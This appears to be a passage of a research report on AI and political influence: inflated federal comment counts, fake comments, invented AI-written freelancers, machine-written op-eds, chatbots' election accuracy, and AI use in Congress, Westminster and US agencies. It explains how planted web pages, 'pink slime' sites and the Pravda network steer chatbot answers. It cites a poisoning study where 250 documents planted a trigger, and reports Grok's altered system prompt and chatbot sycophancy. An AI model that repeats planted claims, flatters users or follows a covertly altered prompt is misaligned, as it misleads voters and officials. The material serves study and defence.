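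Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov, the website where most federal agencies collect comments. A person who attached a file to a comment could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and its total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026).

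Several reporters had already cited such a total, reporting 500,000 comments on a White House budget office proposal to change federal grant rules when about 164,000 had arrived. Marcum and Haddad compared the number of comments the website showed as received with the number agencies had posted.

| Proposal | Shown as received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management (the test) | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Marcum and Haddad's own entry |
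| Rules for federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated entries |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably inflated entries |
| Copyright Office rule on paying royalties | 91,510 | 0 | Probably inflated entries |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | The EPA posts one copy of each mass letter |

Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that somebody inflated the Airbus and copyright totals, but they could think of no other explanation. The comment period for the EPA's proposal closed after the website was fixed, and its large gap shows that a mismatch does not prove manipulation.

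The grant proposal is the clearest case of a false signal passing through one intermediary to others. It took only a number typed into a form, without AI, stolen names or convincing prose. The damage was limited, because 164,000 is still an exceptional number of comments and readers rightly concluded that the proposal was controversial. A total also does not show whether the comments were for or against. An inflated count could do more harm on an obscure rule, where it might make a dispute between two companies look like a public outcry.

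The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question from the form on 4 September. Six days later it relabelled the total to make clear that the figure includes unpublished comments. Marcum and Haddad published their test in July but do not know whether it prompted the change. The website still shows the old totals for the proposals in the table.

### How common the campaigns are

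Most of these campaigns were discovered because someone was careless or boastful. Klink advertised his, the senders in North Carolina included an absurd address, and one supposed writer in Los Angeles thanked the official whose rule he opposed. A campaign with plausible names, varied wording and working email addresses that the forger controlled might never be noticed, so the known cases probably make such campaigns look clumsier than they are.

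Which cases are known also depends on who looked for them. Environmental groups and reporters who cover clean energy uncovered or publicised most of the recent ones, and nearly all of those concern gas, oil or solar power. This may be because fossil fuel companies use the method more than others, as the Sierra Club believes, or because nobody has examined other subjects as closely. People outside industry have also used it, including the student who submitted 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality.

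In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a Trump administration proposal on 401(k) retirement accounts and found some in the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). The same month The Advocate described an apparently fraudulent bot campaign supporting a rule that would restrict gun ownership by transgender people, according to Raw Story's *MAGA fan caught running a massive — and 'clearly fraudulent' — anti-trans bot campaign* (2026). Raw Story is hostile to the administration and was repeating other outlets' reporting, and neither story gives a rate of fake comments that would apply to other proposals.

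Estimating how common fake comments are would require a random sample of decisions, not a list of scandals. Marcum and Haddad used such a sample to study the faulty counter. They drew 300 proposed rules at random from those that had closed between January 2025 and early September 2026, and found that the received and posted totals matched closely for most of them. This suggests that few people had exploited the counter, but the comparison can't detect forged comments, because they raise both totals.

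Measuring forgery would require drawing a second random sample, this time of the people named on the comments, and asking them whether they had written anything. At the response rate in Los Angeles, getting 100 answers would mean contacting about 3,400 people. South Coast AQMD has more than enough names to try this with the CiviClick emails, and phone calls would probably get more answers than its first attempt did. Nastri told his board in March 2026 that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" check. Broader evidence may soon come from federal agencies, since the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises them on procedure, asked in October 2026 for information on how they process comments.

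## Observations of newsrooms and chatbots as sources of political information

Most citizens and many officials learn about issues such as the heater surcharge from the news rather than from public hearings. Editors decide whether a fabrication reaches readers with the outlet's reputation behind it. Chatbots now also provide some of this information, but without an editor, and some people have started trying to change the answers chatbots give.

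### Invented freelancers

In May 2025 the technology magazine Wired removed a feature about couples who marry inside online games such as Minecraft. Its author, "Margaux Blanchard", and several people she quoted appear to be invented. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* reports that Blanchard answered the editor's notes promptly and pleasantly, but after publication she could not give the details that Wired's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the story through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human-written. The editors recognised the fabrication only after checking the story's details and writing to her again. Wired admitted that it had skipped the full fact-check and the senior edit that a first-time contributor should get.

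Tobitt (2025) reported in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* that Business Insider and the magazine Index on Censorship had also published her. Naked Politics, a British site for young people, took down an article on children's mental health services because nobody could trace the experts it cited. Business Insider later deleted at least 34 articles under 13 bylines, according to The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*.

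Other editors had turned Blanchard down after a few simple questions. One asked for her reporting plan and gave a made-up example of the kind of source he wanted, and she said she would interview that person. Another asked for earlier work and received two scholarly papers on which she had pasted her name over the real authors'. He admitted that he might have believed her if he had already seen her name in well-known publications, which suggests that getting into one outlet makes the next one easier to deceive.

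Blanchard's known stories were mostly light features, and her requests for payment suggest that whoever invented her wanted money. Someone with a political aim could waive the fee and avoid the check that exposed her at Wired. But a political story would also face scrutiny that a feature on online weddings does not, because the officials and companies it names can complain to the editor.

*A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Space Daily's new owner invented the engineer as a byline for the site's articles. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026), an editor describes an influx of fake, AI-written pitches at science magazines. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of such mishaps.

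### How much news and opinion a machine wrote

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, measured how common machine-written articles are. They used the AI detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The team included staff of the company that makes Pangram. The detector flagged an article if it classified some or all of the text as machine-written.

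| Articles, June to September 2025 | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All newspapers | 9.1% |
| Papers with a circulation under 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Papers with a circulation over 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Articles in languages other than English | 31.0% |
| News in the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal | 0.7% |
| Opinion pieces in the same three papers | 4.6% |

AI-written text is most common in the newsrooms with the least money, and in national papers it comes mainly from guest contributors. An AI detector flagged pieces by politicians, executives and scientists most often and those by regular columnists almost never. The share of flagged opinion pieces in the three national papers rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025. Of 200 flagged articles examined by hand, only seven disclosed any use of AI.

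The detector's mistakes can't explain these totals. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when few people had access to a chatbot, which suggests it wrongly flags about one human-written piece in a thousand. At that rate, roughly one in 50 of the opinion pieces it flagged in the summer of 2025 was a false alarm. The share of false alarms would be higher if people who read a lot of chatbot prose have begun to write like it.

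An error rate of one in 50 is still too high to show that a particular author used AI. In November 2026 the New York Times ran an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert against cutting off relatives over politics. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the detector Pangram rated more than 70 percent of the essay as AI-generated, and more than 90 percent of several of his other articles. Alpert denies using AI for any of them. If a detector misreads a writer's style once, it will probably do so again, so the other flagged articles add less evidence than they seem to.

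When a reporter asked the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller about his op-ed in the Wall Street Journal in August 2026, he replied that he writes everything with AI. The paper's editorial page editor defended publishing the piece. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the journalism site Nieman Lab asked 24 newspapers about their own policies. None of the editors who answered would follow the Journal, but the Denver Post's editor was certain that her paper had unknowingly published machine-written pieces. The news site New York Focus ran 43 recent op-eds by New York politicians through the detection tool Pangram, which flagged most of them as containing some AI text.

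A machine-written op-ed can still convey its author's views accurately. Helen Jung of The Oregonian pointed out that newspapers have long printed pieces that communications staff wrote for executives and officials. If Druckenmiller holds the views in his article, readers learn what he thinks, whoever or whatever wrote it. Readers would be misled if an author with no settled view simply signed what the model produced, which neither a detector nor an editor can easily discover.

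Factual errors are a clearer problem. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled fully AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one fabricated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. These errors may all have been unintentional. But an editor who misses them would probably also miss a false claim planted in the material a reporter gave the model.

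### Chatbots as a new intermediary

A chatbot that answers a question about a candidate selects and summarises information, as a newspaper does, but no editor sees the answer before the voter does. About 10 percent of Americans use chatbots to get news and 60 percent read AI-generated summaries in search engines, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, reports that one in five likely voters planned to use AI to research a race.

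A firm working for Democratic-aligned consultants produced a lower estimate of 650,000 questions about politics put to chatbots each week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. That is small for a country of more than 250 million adults, and hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that nearly 6 percent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics. The firm presumably counted something narrower.

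Some of this use replaces work that a local reporter might once have done. Few newspapers would cover a school board candidates' forum at length. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that before a school board election, David Rand, who helped run the chatbot experiments in three national elections, uploaded an hour-long video of such a forum and asked an AI system which candidates best matched his views.

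The best-known test of chatbots as voting guides is Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, which covers seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search. Her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, based its questions on what people type into Google. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. A smaller share, 5.9 percent, could have led someone to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

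Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. By then, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to voting information that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

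Other tests gave very different error rates, largely because they asked different things.

| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | 12% outdated or inaccurate |
| The same test in Spanish | The same questions | 18% outdated or inaccurate |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% wrong or outdated |
| Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | Elections in general | Nearly 36% with at least one factual error |

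The last row comes from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), which reports a test that the company Forum AI ran on four chatbots. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so their figures probably overstate the errors in an average state. They also asked each question only once, and mostly through developer interfaces.

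If every likely voter who planned to use AI had asked one question about voting logistics, and chatbots had answered as they did in Gardner's October sample, about 1.2 percent of likely voters would have got an answer that could mislead them (20 percent of 5.9 percent). Fewer would have acted on it, since many people check an official website or already know when to vote. These tests also did not measure how often voters get the rules wrong after asking a friend or using an ordinary search engine.

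A manipulator could exploit the cause of many of these mistakes, although the mistakes themselves are not manipulation. A chatbot that gives the 2024 deadline has usually relied on an old page, and it could rely on a planted page in the same way.

### Changing an answer by publishing a page

A model's training ends well before polling day, so anything current it says about a race has to come from the web, as Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) explain in *Inside AI's election news diet*. People can therefore change its answers without having access to the model.

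1. The chatbot turns the voter's question into one or more web searches.
2. The search returns a list of pages, and the chatbot selects some of them.
3. It writes an answer from those pages and usually cites a few.

A manipulator targets the second step by publishing pages that match the likely search and state the desired answer in a form that is easy to copy, such as a question followed by a short reply. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports that self-serving blog posts can easily put false information into a chatbot's answers.

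Planting pages against a candidate should work better when there is little else to find about her. If someone publishes 20 such pages and 200 others already discuss her, the planted ones make up 9 percent of the total. If she is running for township trustee and only two other pages mention her, the planted ones make up 91 percent. Search engines do not treat all pages alike, so the real shares would differ, but the contrast would remain. Researchers call a subject with few reliable pages a data void.

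Planted text could also enter the data a company uses to train its next model. This route is slower and less certain, because the manipulator has to publish the text before the company collects its data, and the company may filter it out. Any effect would appear months later, without a citation to reveal the source. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in October 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. Changing what a model tells people about a widely discussed politician would probably take far more text, because the planted documents would compete with everything else written about that politician.

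### Candidates who work on their answers

American politicians are already trying to influence what chatbots retrieve about them, mostly in the open. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic facts about him and did not mention his interest in small businesses. He published questions and answers on his campaign website, and the chatbots' answers soon connected his life story to his policies, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal group that recruits candidates, told Marketplace in *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over these answers, but his group builds a tool for influencing chatbots' answers.

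Most campaigns had no plan for chatbots. Pat Dennis, president of the liberal group American Bridge, told NOTUS that nobody had yet written the playbook. A firm called Visigent proposed that the Massachusetts Republican candidate Mike Minogue publish hundreds of policy pages and regularly compare his online profile with chatbots' answers, but Reuters did not establish that his campaign agreed. According to Clement in *Political Ads for Bots?*, media buyers have predicted that up to half of campaign advertising budgets could go toward influencing automated systems by 2032. The prediction deserves little weight because media buyers would earn money from that shift.

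Lloyd made the chatbots' answers more accurate, which helped voters who asked about him. The same method would work just as well for a false claim, and it should work best in races like his. In the 63 close races for Congress and governor that Gardner's nonprofit studied, campaign websites supplied only 4.6 percent of the sources that chatbots cited, while local and regional news supplied 17 percent.

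Chatbots' reliance on local news gives manipulators another way to influence their answers. Partisan websites posing as independent local newspapers shaped chatbots' answers about key races in 2026, according to SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026). When the nonprofit asked about attacks on Democratic candidates, the share of citations to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent, while local news rose to 31 percent and openly partisan outlets reached 8.3 percent. A voter who asks a chatbot about an accusation is therefore more likely to get an answer drawn from the outlets that covered it.

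### The Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to influence chatbots by posting web pages is the pro-Russian Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The sites published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but attract few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, therefore suggested in early 2025 that the articles were meant for the software that collects text for AI models.

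NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, in a leading way, and as someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of their answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues published a small study of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In that study, 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site. The researchers concluded that these references mostly reflect data voids, topics with few reliable sources, and are little evidence that the network had corrupted the models.

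Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked about claims it knew the network had promoted, and it wrote a third of its questions as if a propagandist were asking. The 33 percent figure therefore measures how chatbots respond to questions chosen to expose the problem, not how often an ordinary user would encounter Russian propaganda. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that those companies need the ratings.

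Alyukov and colleagues' explanation is less reassuring than their percentages. If chatbots cite Pravda sites when they find little else, a network that publishes on thousands of obscure subjects will supply the answer on some of them, whether or not anyone planned it. Earlier ISD research, which de la Fuente and colleagues cite, found that hostile actors can influence chatbots by choosing such subjects. Neither study shows that the network changed a model through its training data.

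Chatbots do better on well-covered subjects. In the June 2026 test, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models leading questions about false or disputed claims, such as widespread voting by noncitizens. No model affirmed these claims more than 4 percent of the time. Officials and reporters have debunked such claims for years, so the models had plenty of accurate material to retrieve.

### Grok and the power of the owner

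The company that runs a chatbot can change its answers without publishing anything. It can rewrite the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see, in minutes. In May 2025, Grok made remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, repeating a baseless claim that Elon Musk had promoted. The day after these remarks appeared, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to monitor its answers around the clock.

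Users noticed within hours because the remarks had nothing to do with their questions. A change in how Grok answered questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that between May and July 2025 its answers had moved to the right on more than half, and to the left on about a third. An ordinary user, who sees only the current version, could not have made this comparison. The incident therefore shows that crude steering fails quickly, but it provides little evidence about careful steering. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues found that careful steering had only a slight effect on opinion.

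People in power can also put pressure on owners. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with legal claims because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. In May 2026 a letter to seven technology companies, published by Rep. Lawler's office (2026), warned that a small bias in one system could shape the views of tens of millions of users. An official who frightens a company into changing its chatbot's instructions can affect every answer at once, without planting pages subject by subject, and would leave no forged page or invented person for reporters to find.

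### Where premise 3 holds

AI has made it easy to get a fabrication into an established outlet, as predicted in premise 3. Blanchard got into at least six with emails and some invented quotations. But nobody in the documented newsroom cases appears to have wanted to change a policy, and editors who checked sources stopped her with a few web searches. The evidence shows that editors who skip those checks are easy to deceive, but not that anyone has used AI to steer an established outlet's political coverage.

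Chatbots fit the premise better, since a candidate for a state legislature changed their answers with one page on his website. They also complicate the larger claim that intermediaries are the greater danger. A planted page that reaches voters through a chatbot has to change many minds to affect an election, so it faces all the limits on mass persuasion. It needs to reach far fewer people if the reader is a reporter or a legislator's aide looking into an obscure bill.

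Organised groups probably have the most influence over policy on subjects with little reliable coverage. A search about a regional heater rule or a township's vote on a solar farm may turn up a handful of articles from small papers, which are the most likely to publish machine-written news. If one of them prints a false claim, a chatbot can cite it as local reporting, and a reporter who uses that chatbot for research can repeat it. Nobody has yet traced a false claim through all of these steps.

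## Records of AI use inside legislatures, agencies, parties and interest groups

Legislators' aides, agency lawyers and campaign staff, like reporters, now use chatbots to summarise, draft and advise. These tools could steer an institution's judgement even if nobody outside it has lied.

### Chatbots in Congress

In the summer of 2026 Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. Her office's summary began with garbled text and the words "Claude responded", because an aide had pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* reports that this broke no House rule. When mocked, Luna replied that "most staff use it".

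The newspaper interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and aides, who used chatbots for speeches, press releases, constituents' mail, hearing questions and amendments. One Republican aide uses Microsoft's Copilot to draft changes to spending bills. His subcommittee also used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them. Choosing witnesses matters more than polishing a speech because it determines which facts and interests a committee hears. While working on a housing bill that later passed, Mike Flood, a Republican from Nebraska, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying houses.

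House rules forbid staff from giving a chatbot constituents' personal information or letting it finalise legislation. Most of the aides said they did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case where they had been enforced.

The number of people who work this way is harder to establish. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and staff were using about half of them. POPVOX's *Early signs of AI tool adoption in House of Representatives spending* found $156,693 spent on named AI tools in the chamber's published spending records between January 2025 and March 2026. Almost half, $70,985, was spent in the last three months, 3.5 times the figure for the same months a year earlier. That is still only about $160 per member for the quarter. The records exclude Copilot, which the House bought centrally, and any use of free accounts, so they are a better guide to growth than to total use.

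Luna's "most" may be an overestimate. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, said in Tews (2026), *Can Congress Use AI?*, that many aides had never logged on to ChatGPT and that some members ban AI in their offices. People who agree to talk to a newspaper about chatbots probably like them more than their colleagues do.

Legislators with the fewest staff may rely on AI most. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for policy research, constituents' email, speeches and writing legislation. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists gain influence by giving legislators free labour, a chatbot competes with lobbyists in a legislature like hers, and could make her depend less on them and more on the model's output.

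### Written questions in Westminster

British MPs can put written questions to ministers, who must answer them on the record. Sky News reported that MPs and peers asked 90,331 written questions in 2025, up from 49,125 in 2024. The Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026) counts Commons questions per sitting day, which adjusts for the weeks Parliament lost to the 2024 election.

| Period | Questions per sitting day |
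|---|---|
| 2010 to 2024 | 296 |
| July to December 2024 | 317 |
| January to June 2025 | 451 |
| July to December 2025 | 604 |

Many people suspect that AI caused the rise in parliamentary questions, but the evidence is weak. The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) said that Commons clerks had blamed AI. Sky News, which had reported the doubling in January, attributed the suspicion to unnamed government sources, who have an interest in making the questions look frivolous. The House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that when MPs asked two senior clerks about the rise in June, the clerks described the strain on their office but did not attribute the rise to AI. Two weeks later the Leader of the House, Sir Alan Campbell, told the committee that AI "may be one reason", but offered no evidence.

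No MP whom Sky News asked admitted using AI to write questions. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative, submitted 1,683 between July and December 2025, up from 150 in those months of 2024. He showed the Sky News reporter a running list of subjects on his phone.

The Hansard Society lists AI as one of seven possible causes of the doubling in MPs' questions, but doesn't estimate how much any of them contributed. The others include larger staffs, easier electronic submission, and websites that rank MPs by how much they do. The clerks have also become more lenient, querying 15 percent of questions in the session that began in 2024, down from about 25 percent. But even if MPs had dropped every question the clerks queried, this change would have let only about 13 percent more through (85 in every 100 instead of 75), far too few to explain the doubling.

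The timing also doesn't show whether AI caused the rise in questions. The numbers began to climb in autumn 2024, when ChatGPT had been available for almost two years, though MPs may have been slow to adopt it, and about half of them were new. Ireland had a smaller rise, from just over 40,400 questions in the first seven months of 2025 to about 50,000 in the same months of 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. If the two countries' rises share a cause, it could be AI, but it could equally be social media.

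In May 2026 the Commons gave its clerks an AI feature that lists earlier questions at least 80 percent similar to a new one, for staff to review, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026). On one day it helped them find that 7 of the 16 questions from one MP repeated ones that MP had asked in recent weeks or months. The repeats could have come from software that writes questions on request, or from a busy office that keeps no list of the questions it has asked.

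Whatever the cause, the questions take up officials' time. The government's working estimate is that each answer costs £230, which would put the 2025 total at about £21 million. Sky News's sources said that some civil service teams spent half their time on the questions. This resembles the overload that Wagner describes, except that here it comes from within the government's own system of scrutiny. Officials may be using AI too. A minister told the Lords in February 2026 that they have AI tools to help them draft answers, but that the government does not collect data on how often they use them (Parallel Parliament reprints the reply).

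Parliament's records of its own AI use are just as thin. Everyone with a parliamentary account has a version of Copilot, and "no records are kept" of how they use it, according to Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons* (2025). As an indirect measure, PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* counted the phrase "I rise to speak", which some MPs regard as a sign of ChatGPT. It found the phrase 601 times in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 227 in the same months of 2023. New MPs may just like formal openings, and even an opening written by ChatGPT would not show whether the speaker's argument also came from it.

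### American agencies and the drafting of rules

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. People who attended told ProPublica that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. He asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text of the rule. The following month the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that "we want good enough" and that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

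A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule that had not yet been published. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the government doubted that the department was as far ahead as it claimed.

At the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, introduced a tool called SweetREX in 2025. It compared the department's rules with the laws behind them and recommended keeping, deleting or partly deleting each one, according to FedScoop. Lawyers would then review the recommendations and agency staff would decide. Slides that HUD (2026) released under a freedom of information request assured staff that they were in full control and also told them, "All you do is review the spreadsheet".

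The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* is more critical of the process, saying that the agency presumed the recommendations were correct and made staff justify any disagreement in writing. The Center campaigns against deregulation, but The Independent, relaying a report in Wired, also says that staff who disagreed had to explain why. Because keeping a rule takes more work than accepting its deletion under such a procedure, a tired official may let through deletions she would never have proposed.

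SweetREX is a poor example of accidental bias, though, because the institution's leaders were steering their own employees. The administration wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations, and its staff built the tool to serve that aim.

Official figures don't show how far this has spread. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, ranging from drafting to data analysis, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). When GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, checked 20 agencies' AI inventories for 2022, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. In Britain, officials who draft legislation use AI mostly to check and criticise their drafts, and a human drafter remains responsible, according to ministers' statements in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026).

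### How a draft or summary can tilt a judgement

A writing tool can change its user's opinions. In an experiment published in 2023 by Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions secretly favoured one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a survey afterwards shifted the same way.

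*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 AI-assisted writing sessions. The writers spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, which left less for developing their own ideas. They noticed no influence and felt in full control because they could always change the text. HUD's slides also reassured its staff that they could change the text.

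People often don't edit what AI writes for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals. An AI model then wrote up each opinion as a paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected what they thought. They edited only 23 percent of the paragraphs, and most of the changes were small. Some of the unedited paragraphs were no doubt accurate.

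None of these studies tested officials. An aide writing for her boss usually knows what position she has to defend, which should protect her on familiar subjects, but less so on a technical clause she first saw that morning.

Readers of a summary can't see what it leaves out. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify each public comment as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

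Suppose such a tool sorts 1,000 comments, 500 on each side, and labels 90 percent correctly. If it mislabels 50 comments from each side as neutral, the count is 450 to 450 and the official still sees a tie. If all 100 mistakes are opposing comments labeled neutral, perhaps because angry people write sarcastically, the count is 500 to 400 and the official sees 56 percent support among the remaining comments. The tool's overall accuracy is 90 percent in both cases, so that measure would not reveal the skew.

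Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, explains in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) why errors in AI summaries of public comments are hard to catch. A lawyer can check whether AI has read one court case correctly, but to check a summary of thousands of comments, staff may have to read the comments, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Ascher suggests running the tool on old rules whose comments staff have already analysed, or comparing its summary with a sample that staff pick. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's confident output, and of officials who approve what they have barely read.

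The same mistake can also reach many offices at once. Suppose five committee members each rely on a summary of a bill, and any summary has a 20 percent chance of omitting an important drawback. If five aides each write a summary independently, the chance that three or more members miss the drawback is about 6 percent. If all five members read the same summary, the chance is 20 percent. On average one member in five is misinformed in both cases, but a shared summary is more likely to mislead a majority.

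Congressional offices rely on few suppliers, and OpenAI received about 72 percent of the House spending that POPVOX identified. In practice the risk lies between the two cases, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days and aides word their questions differently. Ascher notes that models also tend to give users the answers they want. A Republican and a Democratic office may therefore get opposite advice from the same chatbot, each confirming its existing beliefs. That would increase members' confidence in their own views more than it would make Congress uniform.

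### Use is not influence

All this could bias a decision, but no record of use shows that it has. Flood might have supported the same housing bill without asking a chatbot, and Luna's amendment would have had the same effect with a readable summary.

In the nearest case, a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants revealed that officials had used ChatGPT to screen them, according to Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. ChatGPT's output fed into the funding decision, but the disclosure doesn't show which grants the officials would have spared if they had read the applications themselves.

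Learning whether AI tools change what staff decide or advise would require a comparison. An agency could have two teams review the same rules, one with the tool's recommendations and one without, and count how many rules each team deleted. A legislature could give randomly chosen aides summaries from different models and compare the advice they write. Both studies would be inexpensive, and neither would require deceiving anyone about a real law, which was the obstacle to testing whether forged letters affect votes.

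### Interest groups

AI can help an interest group read and draft bills, find allies, and write to officials. The AI researcher John Nay tested part of this in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023). He gave a model summaries of bills in Congress and descriptions of companies, and asked it which bills mattered to which company. It was right 75 percent of the time, while always answering "not relevant" would have been right 71 percent of the time. For relevant bills, it also drafted a letter asking the sponsor for changes. That 2022 model was barely useful, but current ones are far better at reading legislation. A charity that could never afford to pay someone to follow every bill can now use software to do it.

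Using AI to find allies may favour groups that are already strong, because it relies on records of past contacts, which a new group lacks. One Republican press aide told The Washington Post that he had loaded years of contacts and text messages into Claude and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, including what he had offered them and how it went. When his boss wanted a television interview about surveillance law, the tool found a contact at once. A lobbying firm could do the same with legislators.

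Writing to officials has become so easy that it may stop influencing them. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah complained in the Commons that "lobbyist spam" and foreign bots flooded her inbox, and that Copilot kept offering to write to her constituents but would not help her manage their mail (Hansard's *Technology* (2025)). As officials learn to ignore letters, groups that can get meetings gain an advantage.

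Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype*, a May 2026 memo from the consumer group Public Citizen, advises campaigners to be cautious about vendors that use AI to generate comments. It also states as fact that AI wrote the 20,000 emails against the Los Angeles heater rules, though nobody has established this. Advocacy groups are intermediaries too, and they can pass on false information without using AI.

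These examples fit the inference from Hall and Deardorff's model that easier drafting helps small groups but connections remain decisive. Lobbyists' disclosures list clients and fees but not software, so researchers can't use them to tell whether small groups or strong ones gain more. Researchers would learn more by following small groups that adopt these tools and checking whether legislators take up more of their amendments.

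### Parties, targeting and organising

Parties use AI for many of the same tasks as legislators' offices, and many of the same people write for both. An aide to one Republican member told The Washington Post that offices with looser rules on AI had an unfair advantage, because her office "could churn out so many op-eds" if it relaxed its rules.

The case that AI improves voter targeting is weaker. In the survey experiments, tailoring an argument added little to its effect, and AI did better at getting people to act when they already agreed.

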